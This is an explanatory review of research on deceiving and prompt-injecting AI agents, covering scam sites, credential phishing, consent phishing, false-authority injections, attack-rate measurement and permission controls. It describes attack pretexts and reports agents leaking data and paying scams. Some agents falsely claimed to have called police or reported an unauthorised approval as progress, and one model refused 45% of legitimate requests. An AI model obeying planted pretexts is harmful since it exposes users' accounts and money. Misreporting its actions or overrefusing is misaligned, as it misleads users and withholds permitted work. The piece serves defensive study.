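Phishing gives someone a false belief, for example that an email comes from their bank, and lets them act on it. AI agents make similar mistakes. In experiments with simulated money and accounts, they have paid fraudulent shops, typed passwords into fake login pages and sent money to strangers posing as relatives. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) defines such deception as misleading influence that exploits how AI systems respond to cues of credibility, authority or obligation. This definition doesn't assume human psychology, so these mistakes can be called deception without a theory of what happens inside the model.

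### Who makes the mistake

A false site, sender or pretext can deceive the agent itself. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was filling in a survey when a pop-up asked it to verify the user's identity. The agent submitted the user's personal details without any warning. The agent makes the error, and the attack exploits its permission to enter the user's data in forms. Such attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average across five open-source agent frameworks, all running the older model GPT-4o.

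A deceived agent can also pass the deception on to its user, for instance by including an attacker's link in an email summary. The attack needs only the agent's permission to read outside material and report on it, because the user then takes the harmful action with their own access rights. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants perceived the attack, although 75.3% felt confident that they could spot AI risks. Li and colleagues suggest that people are wary of unsolicited emails, but with an agent they mostly want to know whether it has finished its task.

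In consent phishing, an attacker tricks a person into granting an application access to their account. The attacker registers the application with a provider such as Microsoft and lures the person, who is already signed in, to the provider's genuine consent screen. If the person approves, the application can read their mail, for example. The attack exploits both the person's mistake and their right to give other applications access. The attacker never needs the password, so a physical security key at sign-in does little to help.

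Datadog Security Labs' *Cophish* (2025) demonstrated consent phishing with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chatbots. The chatbot's page has a genuine Microsoft address, but its "Login" button can lead to a consent request for a malicious application. The chatbot can then send the attacker the resulting token, a string that gives its holder access to the account. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked to steal OAuth*, that access can extend to emails, chats and calendars. SC Media's *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign* reports that Microsoft said it planned to address the technique. The attack deceives the user rather than a model, since the chatbot only makes the request look trustworthy. Of the countermeasures TechRadar lists, restricting which applications users can approve addresses the problem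 most directly.

An agent working in a signed-in browser can be tricked into approving access to an account, just as a person can. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, asked agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 to summarise a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page said that an outstanding access review was blocking the work. The agents followed a link, approved an unknown application's access to the account, and in one case reported this to the user as progress. In a second scenario, they registered an outside address to receive the account's billing data. All 73 attack runs succeeded. None of the 92 runs with a harmless note led to such an action.

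Seven of 10 consent attacks on Haiku 4.5 still succeeded after it was told that only the user's task could authorise an approval. A check at the service, which compared each request with what the user's task had authorised, stopped all 70 attacks that Hossen ran against it. The note told the agent which option to choose, so the attack used prompt injection as well as a false pretext. The 73 runs also repeat only two scenarios on a purpose-built site, so the 100% rate is weak evidence of how often such attacks would work elsewhere.

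### A false belief instead of a command

Unlike a planted instruction, a deceptive page may contain no command. For example, a fake shop shows a product, a price and a payment button, and the instruction to buy comes from the user. The harmful action looks like a reasonable step in the user's task, so a filter that searches for commands can miss the page. Training a model to ignore instructions on web pages doesn't help much either, because the agent is following its user.

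*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested deception with and without commands. A language model posing as someone the user trusts chatted with the user's agent over many turns. It might start by asking for $50 for parking and work up to a $3,000 deposit for surgery. An attack counted as successful if the agent made an unauthorised payment or leaked sensitive information. On the Chinese version of the test, success rates ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

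The researchers then added explicit commands to the conversations, such as an order to ignore safety rules. The attack's success rate rose for eight of the 11 models and fell for three. It rose from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, probably because the commands made the model more cautious. A model's resistance to planted commands is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to plausible lies.

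The agents could have checked many of the attacker's claims, for instance by contacting the supposed relative, but on average they checked only about 14.5% of them. Some agents claimed to have called the police without using any tool to do so. Attacks on GPT-5.4 had a low success rate partly because it was cautious in general, refusing 45% of legitimate requests. Attacks succeeded much more often at the difficulty level where the agents couldn't check claims, and He and colleagues conclude that the ability to check is the main defence. But the attacker also knew more about the victim at that level, so either or both changes could explain the increase.

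A false identity can also make a planted instruction more effective. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks hidden in long documents, including a false-authority attack that posed as a message from someone like an IT administrator. In one task, a model summarised an email thread, and an attack succeeded if the summary contained the attacker's link. This is the same deception through a summary described earlier, except that the test had no user to click the link.

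| Model | No attack | Plain injection | False authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-llm-7b-chat | 2% | 36% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 21% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 91% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 68% |

These are all older models. For the newer GPT-5.6, Liu and colleagues report only an average over four tasks. False authority succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 8% when there was no attack. The false-authority text still includes a request, so the table shows how much a pretext can raise a request's success rate, not the effect of a lie on its own.

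Liu and colleagues also ran nine detectors on the email threads. Four of them flagged at most 1% of harmless threads but missed 85% to 100% of the attacks. The other five flagged 43% to 100% of harmless threads, which would make them unusable for most people's mail. The detectors may have missed some attacks because each was a small part of a long thread.

### OpenAI's advice to designers

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering. It cites a 2025 email that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. The email claimed that the recipient's assistant had authority to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee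 process.

OpenAI says that filters placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss such attacks, because catching them means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It therefore asks designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get a refund, so the company's software caps the amount, however convincing the story. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an agent that a person in the same job would face.

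A ChatGPT safeguard called Safe Url tries to detect when the model is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. When it does, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer, which works equally well whether the attacker gave the model a command or lied to it.

Limits on an agent's permissions help less when the harmful action is the one the user requested. An agent allowed to spend $200 on a television can lose $200 at a fake shop without exceeding any limit. Whether the shop is legitimate then matters more than how much the agent may spend, and several recent studies have tested whether agents can tell real shops from fake ones.

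### Scam sites, fake logins and phishing emails

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. The agents ran on six recent models, several of which were their makers' smaller, cheaper versions. The researchers counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, such as confirming a payment. Deception rates ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Agents were deceived in 28% of scams designed to obtain a payment, but only 2% of those designed to obtain passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

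In 45% of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which the site said would not count towards the rent, and then paid it. Agents that proceeded despite raising a concern usually cited the user's request as their reason, sometimes treating a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them.

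A one-sentence warning that some sites may be scams cut deception by 24 percentage points in the three models tested with it, and lowered completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. Recognising fraud was therefore evidently not the main difficulty. Telling the agents that their payments were real made almost no difference. Each scam site showed a warning sign before the final step, but the researchers had to add one to about half of the sites. Many real scams reveal nothing until after the payment, so agents might do worse against those.

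Agents gave out passwords far more often when the user asked them to log in than when a message in an inbox did. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents invented account details and tested them in two settings. In one, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in. In the other, the user asked the agent only to sort an inbox, which contained a message asking for a login. Each phishing case was paired with a legitimate one. The table gives the share of phishing cases in which the agent leaked information, and the share of legitimate cases in which it submitted nothing.

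| Model | Asked to log in: leaked | Asked to log in: submitted nothing | Sorting mail: leaked | Sorting mail: submitted nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

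A seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B, leaked in 76.7% of cases where the user asked for a login. Ahmed and colleagues count every legitimate case without a submission as a false refusal. That seems harsh for the inbox setting, where an agent that sorts the mail without logging in anywhere has arguably done what its user asked.

The leak rates also include a kind of case that few people would call phishing. In one eighth of the phishing cases, the page had the correct address but an unencrypted connection. Opus 4.8 leaked in 90.6% of these when the user asked for a login, but in only 9.4% of cases with a misspelled address. The unencrypted pages therefore contributed about

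0.906 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points

of its 31.2%. Giving agents the official address and telling them to compare it with the link helped most models. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more legitimate logins as well.

An attacker can also add a false login prompt to a page that doesn't require a login. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on copies of ordinary web pages in *LoginTrap*, and agents submitted private information 86% of the time on average.

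Old phishing emails are a poor test of whether an AI agent can be deceived. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) found in *AgentPhishing* that six agents safely handled every phishing email from public collections. The researchers then used the agents' responses to develop more persuasive emails, which contained no commands to override instructions. They tried these emails on nine other agents. Four caught fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%. Most of the other five resisted well, so susceptibility varied far more between agents than the old emails suggested.

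The emails that worked best tended to pose as part of a task already under way. One thanked the recipient for a project update and asked for an access token needed for the next step. Emails that relied on authority and urgency were easier to catch, and GPT-5.4 caught all of them in a small follow-up test. The detection rates in that follow-up are all multiples of one twelfth, so each is probably based on about a dozen emails. False authority did succeed in Liu and colleagues' summaries, but the models there only had to repeat a link. The agents in the phishing test were deciding how to handle a suspicious email and could report it, which may explain the difference.

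### Are agents easier to deceive than people?

None of the scam and phishing tests above gave the same tasks to people. The closest comparisons between agents and people involve dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order. Dark patterns are usually milder than fraud, but like fraud, they work without giving the agent a command.

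In *DECEPTICON* (2025), 200 people who didn't know that the pages contained dark patterns attempted the same web tasks as agents. The patterns worked on people 31.0% of the time on pages made for the study and 33.4% on real ones, compared with more than 70% for agents. *SusBench* (2025) found no statistically significant overall difference among people and agents (p = 0.18), though a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only 29 human participants. Those participants avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the best of five agents avoided 68.3%.

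In both studies, people fell for roughly a third of the patterns. The results for agents differed, so the choice of agents and patterns probably matters more than any general difference between humans and machines. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents on 16 types of dark pattern and found that they failed for different reasons. People took mental shortcuts and agreed out of habit, while agents often missed the pattern or put finishing the task first. Having a person work with the agent introduced new vulnerabilities rather than simply combining their strengths.

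## How is attack success measured, and why do the figures differ so much?

The success rates reported so far run from 0.1% to 100%. The way researchers run and score a test can affect the result as much as differences in how well models resist attacks. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a 0.56% success rate for prompt injections against Claude Opus 5 working as a coding agent, and in September it reported 90.93% for the same model doing the same kind of work.

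### Attempts and scenarios

Researchers measure attack success in two ways. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A scenario pairs a task for the agent with a goal for the attacker.

In the July test, Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade made 8,000 attempts, 200 at each of 40 scenarios. About 45 attempts succeeded, or 0.56%. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, so the scenario-level rate was 32.5%. The 0.56% figure is closer to the risk from someone who plants a single untested page, while 32.5% is closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve by trying again after each failure.

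The two rates can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic switched on its injection detectors, the attempt-level rate for Claude Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but someone who saw only one of the two measures would think the result was clearer than it was.

A scenario-level success rate means little without the number of attempts per scenario. In the same card, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios. That is a much lower rate than 13 of 40, but the browser attacker had only 10 attempts at each scenario.

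### The chance of success within several attempts

Some reports give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within k attempts. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and no attempt affects another, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On the Gray Swan benchmark in the July card, a single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. For 15 attempts the formula gives

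1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ ≈ 0.030, or 3.0%

and the measured figure was 2.0%. Rounding could account for most of that gap, since a true rate of 0.15% would also appear as 0.2% and would predict 2.2%. Rounding can't explain the larger gaps for other models. The table adds the results given earlier for GPT 5.6 Sol and, from The Decoder, for Claude Opus 4.5, along with a result for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 card.

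| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula overshoots every time, and for Opus 4.5 it overshoots by more as attempts increase. The clustering of successes in a few weak scenarios would produce this pattern, because repeated successes in the same scenario count only once. Suppose that attacks on some model work 15.5% of the time in two scenarios out of ten and never work in the other eight. The average is 3.1%, the same as for GPT 5.6 Sol. Over 15 attempts at each scenario, an attacker has a 92% chance of breaking each weak one and no chance of breaking the rest, so the overall success rate is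 about 18%, not the 38% that the formula predicts.

Shade's attacks on Opus 5 while it operated a screen are a clearer example. About 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. By the formula, 200 attempts per scenario should produce at least one success in 66% of scenarios, or about nine of the 14. But all the successes came in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%.

### What a rate of zero can rule out

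Dependence between attempts causes more trouble when a test finds no successes at all. A rate of 0% in a finite test is compatible with a true rate somewhat above zero, and statisticians have a quick way to say how far above. If the true rate is p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3/n

If an attack fails in all n attempts, the rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on its true success rate. If the true rate were above 3/n, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

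Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested a defence in which extra language models screen incoming requests or check outgoing answers. They report 400 runs on two older models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B, and a success rate of 0% with the defence on. Taken at face value, the rule of three gives

3/400 = 0.0075, or 0.75%

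That bound is too low because the defence was turned off in 200 of the 400 runs for comparison. With only the 200 defended runs counted, the bound doubles to 1.5%.

The 200 defended runs also repeated a much smaller set of 55 distinct attacks. If a defence stops an attack once, it will probably stop the same attack again, so a repeat adds less information than a new attack would. If repeats add nothing, the real sample size is 55:

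3/55 ≈ 0.055, or 5.5%

The right bound for this set of runs lies somewhere between 1.5% and 5.5%, depending on how much the outcomes of repeated runs vary.

Even 5.5% is too favourable to the new defences, because the 200 runs cover three systems. The two that use extra language models had 50 runs each and, judging by how Hossain and colleagues divide their attacks, only 15 distinct attacks each. The rule of three slightly overstates the upper bound for a sample that small, but the exact calculation still gives 18%. The third system was a simple filter built on patterns from the same collection of attacks it was tested on, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed.

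The same arithmetic applies to better-resourced tests. Anthropic recorded no successful attacks against Opus 5 with the strongest protections on, in 1,290 attempts across 129 browser scenarios. The upper bound on the success rate is about 0.2% if every attempt is independent, and 2.3% if each scenario counts as a single independent trial.

All these bounds assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. That assumption is reasonable for accidents but poor for people who can study a defence and look for an attack it misses.

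### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed evaluation replays a list of known attacks, while an adaptive one lets the attacker adjust to the defence. Many papers proposing defences rely on fixed evaluations, which take little effort to run and are easy to repeat. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured the difference by re-testing 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

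Two of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and the researchers tested the other ten against prompt injection. Some add text to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task, and others train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, which are separate models that flag suspicious text. The last two run a hidden check that an injection should disturb, and they depend on the attacker not knowing what it is.

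All the attacks repeated the same loop of proposing candidates, scoring how close they came to succeeding, and revising the best ones. In one version, a language model rewrote promising candidates for up to 800 queries per scenario. In another, reinforcement learning trained an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. The researchers also used a method that needs access to the target model's internals against one defence, and ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000. For each defence, they picked the methods they thought most likely to work. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all.

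The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The attacks achieved every goal in the test against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks.

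The next table shows results for the automated search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated workplace and travel tools. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with the benchmark. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive search |
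|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. A researcher who used only the fixed attack would conclude that the model was already safe, and any defence added to it would appear to work perfectly.

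Part of the difference between the fixed and adaptive columns comes from the number of attempts. The template apparently had one try at each scenario, while the search had up to 800 but rarely needed that many. In scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged across defences from 13 to 46 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 38 to 110 against GPT-5 Mini.

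Attackers also succeed more often when they know how a defence works. Against MELON, one of the two defences that rely on a hidden check, the search succeeded 76% of the time on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 when the attacker had no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its design.

The k-attempt formula underestimates the success of attackers who learn from their failures, which is the opposite of the error that clustering causes. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against Data Sentinel, the other defence with a hidden check, the attacker's early attempts all failed. Partway through training it found a few that partly worked, and it then improved quickly. The formula, applied to the early attempts, would have predicted almost no chance of success however long the attacker continued.

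The results are weaker evidence against some defences than the headline result implies. Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to just under 50%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise those figures, which is plausible given how the contest went, but they didn't test this. A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still be useful against someone who gives up after twenty tries. The search also received the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. The researchers left out defences that settle an agent's plan before it reads outside content, because the attack would have been certain to fail against them in most of the scenarios.

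### People against automated attackers

The contest and the automated search overlapped in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario while the search had a single run. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

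The same participants had a much lower success rate when each attempt is counted separately. Against GPT-5 with MELON, between 1% and 2.5% of their submissions succeeded. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON and thinking mode off, the rate rounded to 0.0%, even though participants beat every challenge in the contest. Presumably a few attempts succeeded and a great many failed.

For each of five defences, Nasr and colleagues ran the same scenario with and without the defence on six model configurations. In 17 of those 30 comparisons, the attempt-level rate was higher with the defence on. With the PromptGuard filter, for example, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The rate also depends on how participants behaved, so this rise doesn't show that the filter helped the attackers. The contest paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which gave participants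 with a working attack a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each version that still worked raised the rate. Participants also varied in skill and chose how much effort to spend on each challenge. Attempt-level rates from an open contest are therefore a poor way to compare defences.

### How one model's figure moved

The published results for Opus 5 as a coding agent, with thinking mode on, show several of these effects. Each test covered 40 scenarios.

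| Test | Detectors | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Off | 0.56% | 13 |
| July 2026 | On | 0.18% | 4 |
| September 2026, fallback answers counted | Off | 2.68% | 27 |
| September 2026, fallback answers counted | On | 0.39% | 11 |
| September 2026, stronger attacker | Off | 90.93% | 40 |
| September 2026, stronger attacker | On | 18.21% | 40 |

The rise from 0.56% to 2.68% probably has little to do with Opus 5 itself. In the September test, 57% of the valid responses came from the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is easier to attack. In July, attacks on Opus 4.8 had succeeded 7.03% of the time. If both models had kept their July rates, the mixture would have scored

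0.57 × 7.03% + 0.43 × 0.56% ≈ 4.2%

The actual figure was lower, perhaps because the requests that went to Opus 4.8 weren't typical, but fallback can easily explain the increase. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no fallback in this test, scored 0.31% in July and 0.3% in September. The July figure better describes the model, but what a customer gets is closer to the September one.

The rate rose to 90.93% because the attacker was stronger. Gray Swan had trained the new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The change also reversed the ranking of Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 between two tables in the same document. Attacks succeeded less often on Opus 5 with the earlier attacker (2.68%, compared with 9.26% on Fable 5.1), but much more often with the stronger one (90.93%, compared with 56.87%).

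The earlier Shade was also less adaptive than it sounds. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against the newest ones. The 0.56% therefore partly measures how well methods learned on older models work on Opus 5. Anthropic's browser test in September had a similar limit because testers developed the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 before using them on later models.

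Mistakes in the set-up can also change a figure. Gray Swan found that its earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking on the Claude 5 models, because an API default had changed. The error didn't affect the 0.56% figure, which came from a run with thinking on. But the rate for Opus 5 operating a screen "without thinking" rose from 0.39% in July to 3.57% in September. The September test also counted fallback answers, so the published figures don't show how much of the increase came from fixing the error.

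Thinking also has no consistent effect. For Opus 4.8 in July, it lowered the attack success rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. The type of task can matter more than any setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a screen.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later in September and wrote that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its card. Opus 5's results range from under 1% to over 90%, so readers can infer little about the absolute risk from that comparison.

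### Who decides that an attack succeeded

A person or a program must label each attempt a success or a failure. A program can do this when success leaves a definite trace, such as an email in the outbox or a deleted file. Programs are consistent, but they check only for what their programmers anticipated. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the automatic check was sometimes wrong, and human judges ruled on appeals. Participants were unlikely to appeal when wrongly credited with a success, so the appeals probably corrected missed successes more often than false ones.

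Many jailbreak tests can't use such a program, because whether an answer is harmful depends on its meaning. Researchers often have another language model judge the answer. This scales well, but an attack can fool the judge too. An automated attacker that learns from a score may also find ways to raise the score without achieving its goal. Nasr and colleagues saw this when testing StruQ, a defence that trains a model to separate instructions from data. The attacker learned to exploit language models' tendency to repeat text, which earned high scores but gave no information about the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. Human review is the most trustworthy of the three methods for unclear cases, but it's too slow for tens of thousands of attempts.

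Judging errors matter most when the true rate is low. Suppose that attacks succeed 0.2% of the time, and that a judge catches every real success but also mislabels 1% of failures as successes. The measured rate would be

0.002 + 0.998 × 0.01 ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%

which is six times the true rate. The same judge would barely change a true rate of 60%. The differences between the best current models are often a few tenths of a percentage point, so even a rare judging error could decide which of them comes first.

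Attack success rates also depend on how the judge defines success. AgentDojo normally counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's. Nasr and colleagues did not require the agent to complete the user's task in their main results, which can only raise the rate. The Gray Swan contest described earlier made success harder by usually requiring the agent to hide the harmful action from the user.

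### Baselines and utility

Models sometimes produce the harmful outcome without an attack, so a test needs a no-attack baseline to measure how often this happens. In the long-document tests described earlier, the false-authority attacks raised GPT-5.6's rate of harmful outcomes about 53 percentage points above its baseline.

A test of a defence also needs a baseline that measures how often attacks succeed with the defence off. In Hossain and colleagues' baseline, attacks succeeded 20% to 30% of the time. But in three of their ten categories, covering 150 cases, no attack succeeded against the unprotected models, so those cases can't show that the defence works.

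Judging a defence also requires measuring utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. In the AgentDojo tests, PIGuard held the adaptive search to 71%, its lowest success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but utility fell from 74% to 39%. Some of the protection may have come from blocking so much, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would survive if the filter were tuned to raise fewer false alarms. PromptGuard left utility almost unchanged at 72%, but the search succeeded 94% of the time. Hossain and colleagues write that their defence preserved normal use, but they give no completion rate for legitimate requests, so a reader can't tell how much refusing too often contributed to the 0% attack success rate.

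## Does limiting what a model may reach and do reduce successful attacks?

Permission controls can work even when the model follows an injected instruction, because they limit what it can do next. The simplest case for them is in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which argues that stealing data through an agent requires three things: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. If any one of them is missing, the attacker can't get the data, even if the injection takes over the model completely.

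An email assistant can usually read private mail, receive messages from strangers and send data out. It needs the first ability to be useful, and the second is hard to avoid, so the operator's realistic option is to remove the third. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of data theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. He notes that the vendors usually fixed the problem by closing the route the data had taken.

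Finding every route by which data can leave is hard, since loading an image or clicking a link can be enough to send it out. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the agent didn't need a tool to leak data. An instruction planted in a spreadsheet made the model include other customers' details in its answer, and the Mac terminal program that displayed the answer then sent them over the internet. Users can also create the dangerous combination themselves by connecting tools from different sources. One connector for the code-sharing site GitHub had all three parts on its own: it could read bug reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish changes where the attacker could see them.

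Willison's condition applies only to data theft. An agent with no way to send data out can still delete files, shut down a server or give its user a false summary. It can also save a malicious rule from an untrusted document in its long-term memory. Chang and colleagues point out that the agent may then treat that rule as trusted guidance in a later session.

### Agents with broad access

In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when only the model's own judgement limits them. They gave agents 122 working tools for managing cloud servers, email, files and other resources, inside an isolated test environment. They ran 100 legitimate requests, each with five randomly chosen injections, on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3. Of the injections they had generated, 36% were meant to steal data, and the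 rest were meant to disrupt infrastructure, destroy data, tamper with the user's work or exhaust resources.

Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agents chose each step as they went along, and 79.05% of the time when they wrote a plan first. Planning lowered the success rate for three of the models but raised it slightly for DeepSeek-V3, from 85.8% to 87.8%. Nothing prevented the agents from departing from their plans. Attacks meant to destroy data succeeded 88% to 98% of the time without a plan, depending on the model, and 73% to 93% with one.

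These figures are a baseline, since Zhang and colleagues did not test agents with narrower access. The study therefore can't show how much of the damage came from the broad privileges. They also don't explain how they judged whether an attack had succeeded, and the models are no longer the newest. But the results suggest that these models rarely avoided using a dangerous tool just because the action was irreversible.

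### Allow-lists

An allow-list is the simplest permission control. Before the agent starts, the operator lists the tools it may call and, if needed, the addresses it may contact. Each time the model proposes an action, ordinary code outside the model checks it against the list and blocks it if it isn't there. An attacker who plants text that changes what the model proposes still can't use that text to change the list.

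An allow-list does not prevent misuse of the tools on it. If an assistant has to send email, its list must include the email tool, and an attacker can use that tool too. The operator can also list permitted recipients, which helps when they are known in advance, as with a company's internal reports.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared an allow-list with stricter controls. They gave two small open-weight models 13 tasks and 12 tools, and planted an instruction in material the models had to read. They tested each control against 156 attacks per model. They recorded separately how often the model proposed the attacker's action and how often the attacker's goal was carried out, a distinction most studies don't make.

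| Control | Qwen2.5-1.5B: proposed | Qwen2.5-1.5B: carried out | Qwen2.5-7B: proposed | Qwen2.5-7B: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Tool allow-list | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple checks on details | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Stricter checks on details | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Rules tied to the user's task | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |

The models proposed the attacker's action about as often whichever control was in place, so the controls reduced successful attacks without making the models harder to fool. The allow-list alone still let most of the attacks through.

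### Rules checked before each action

The other controls in the table also check the details of an action, such as the recipient of an email or the file to be changed. The strictest one bases its rules on the current request. If the user asks the agent to send one report to one colleague, the code permits that email and blocks any other. It also restricts sending after the agent has read confidential data. This applies Willison's condition while the agent works, without permanently removing a tool.

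Behind this strictest control, all the remaining successes came from a single task. The user had asked for a status report, and the attacker got the agent to write a false statement in it. On the larger model, 12 of the 156 attacks succeeded:

12/156 = 1/13 ≈ 7.7%

Each of the 13 tasks faced 12 attacks. All 12 attacks on the task that involved writing a report succeeded, and every attack on the other tasks failed. More checks on tools and recipients would not have stopped the successful attacks, because the user had authorised the agent to write the report and the code could not detect that its contents were false.

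Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero result on the other tasks is partly built in, because the rules permitted exactly the actions the test counted as authorised. An operator would have to work out those rules for each new request and would sometimes get them wrong. How well the controls are coded also matters. When the researchers ran 33 disguised versions of harmful actions directly through the controls, the allow-list let through 27, the simple checks 18, the stricter checks 6 and the task-based rules 1. The simple and stricter checks did equally well in the table only because the two models didn't disguise their actions.

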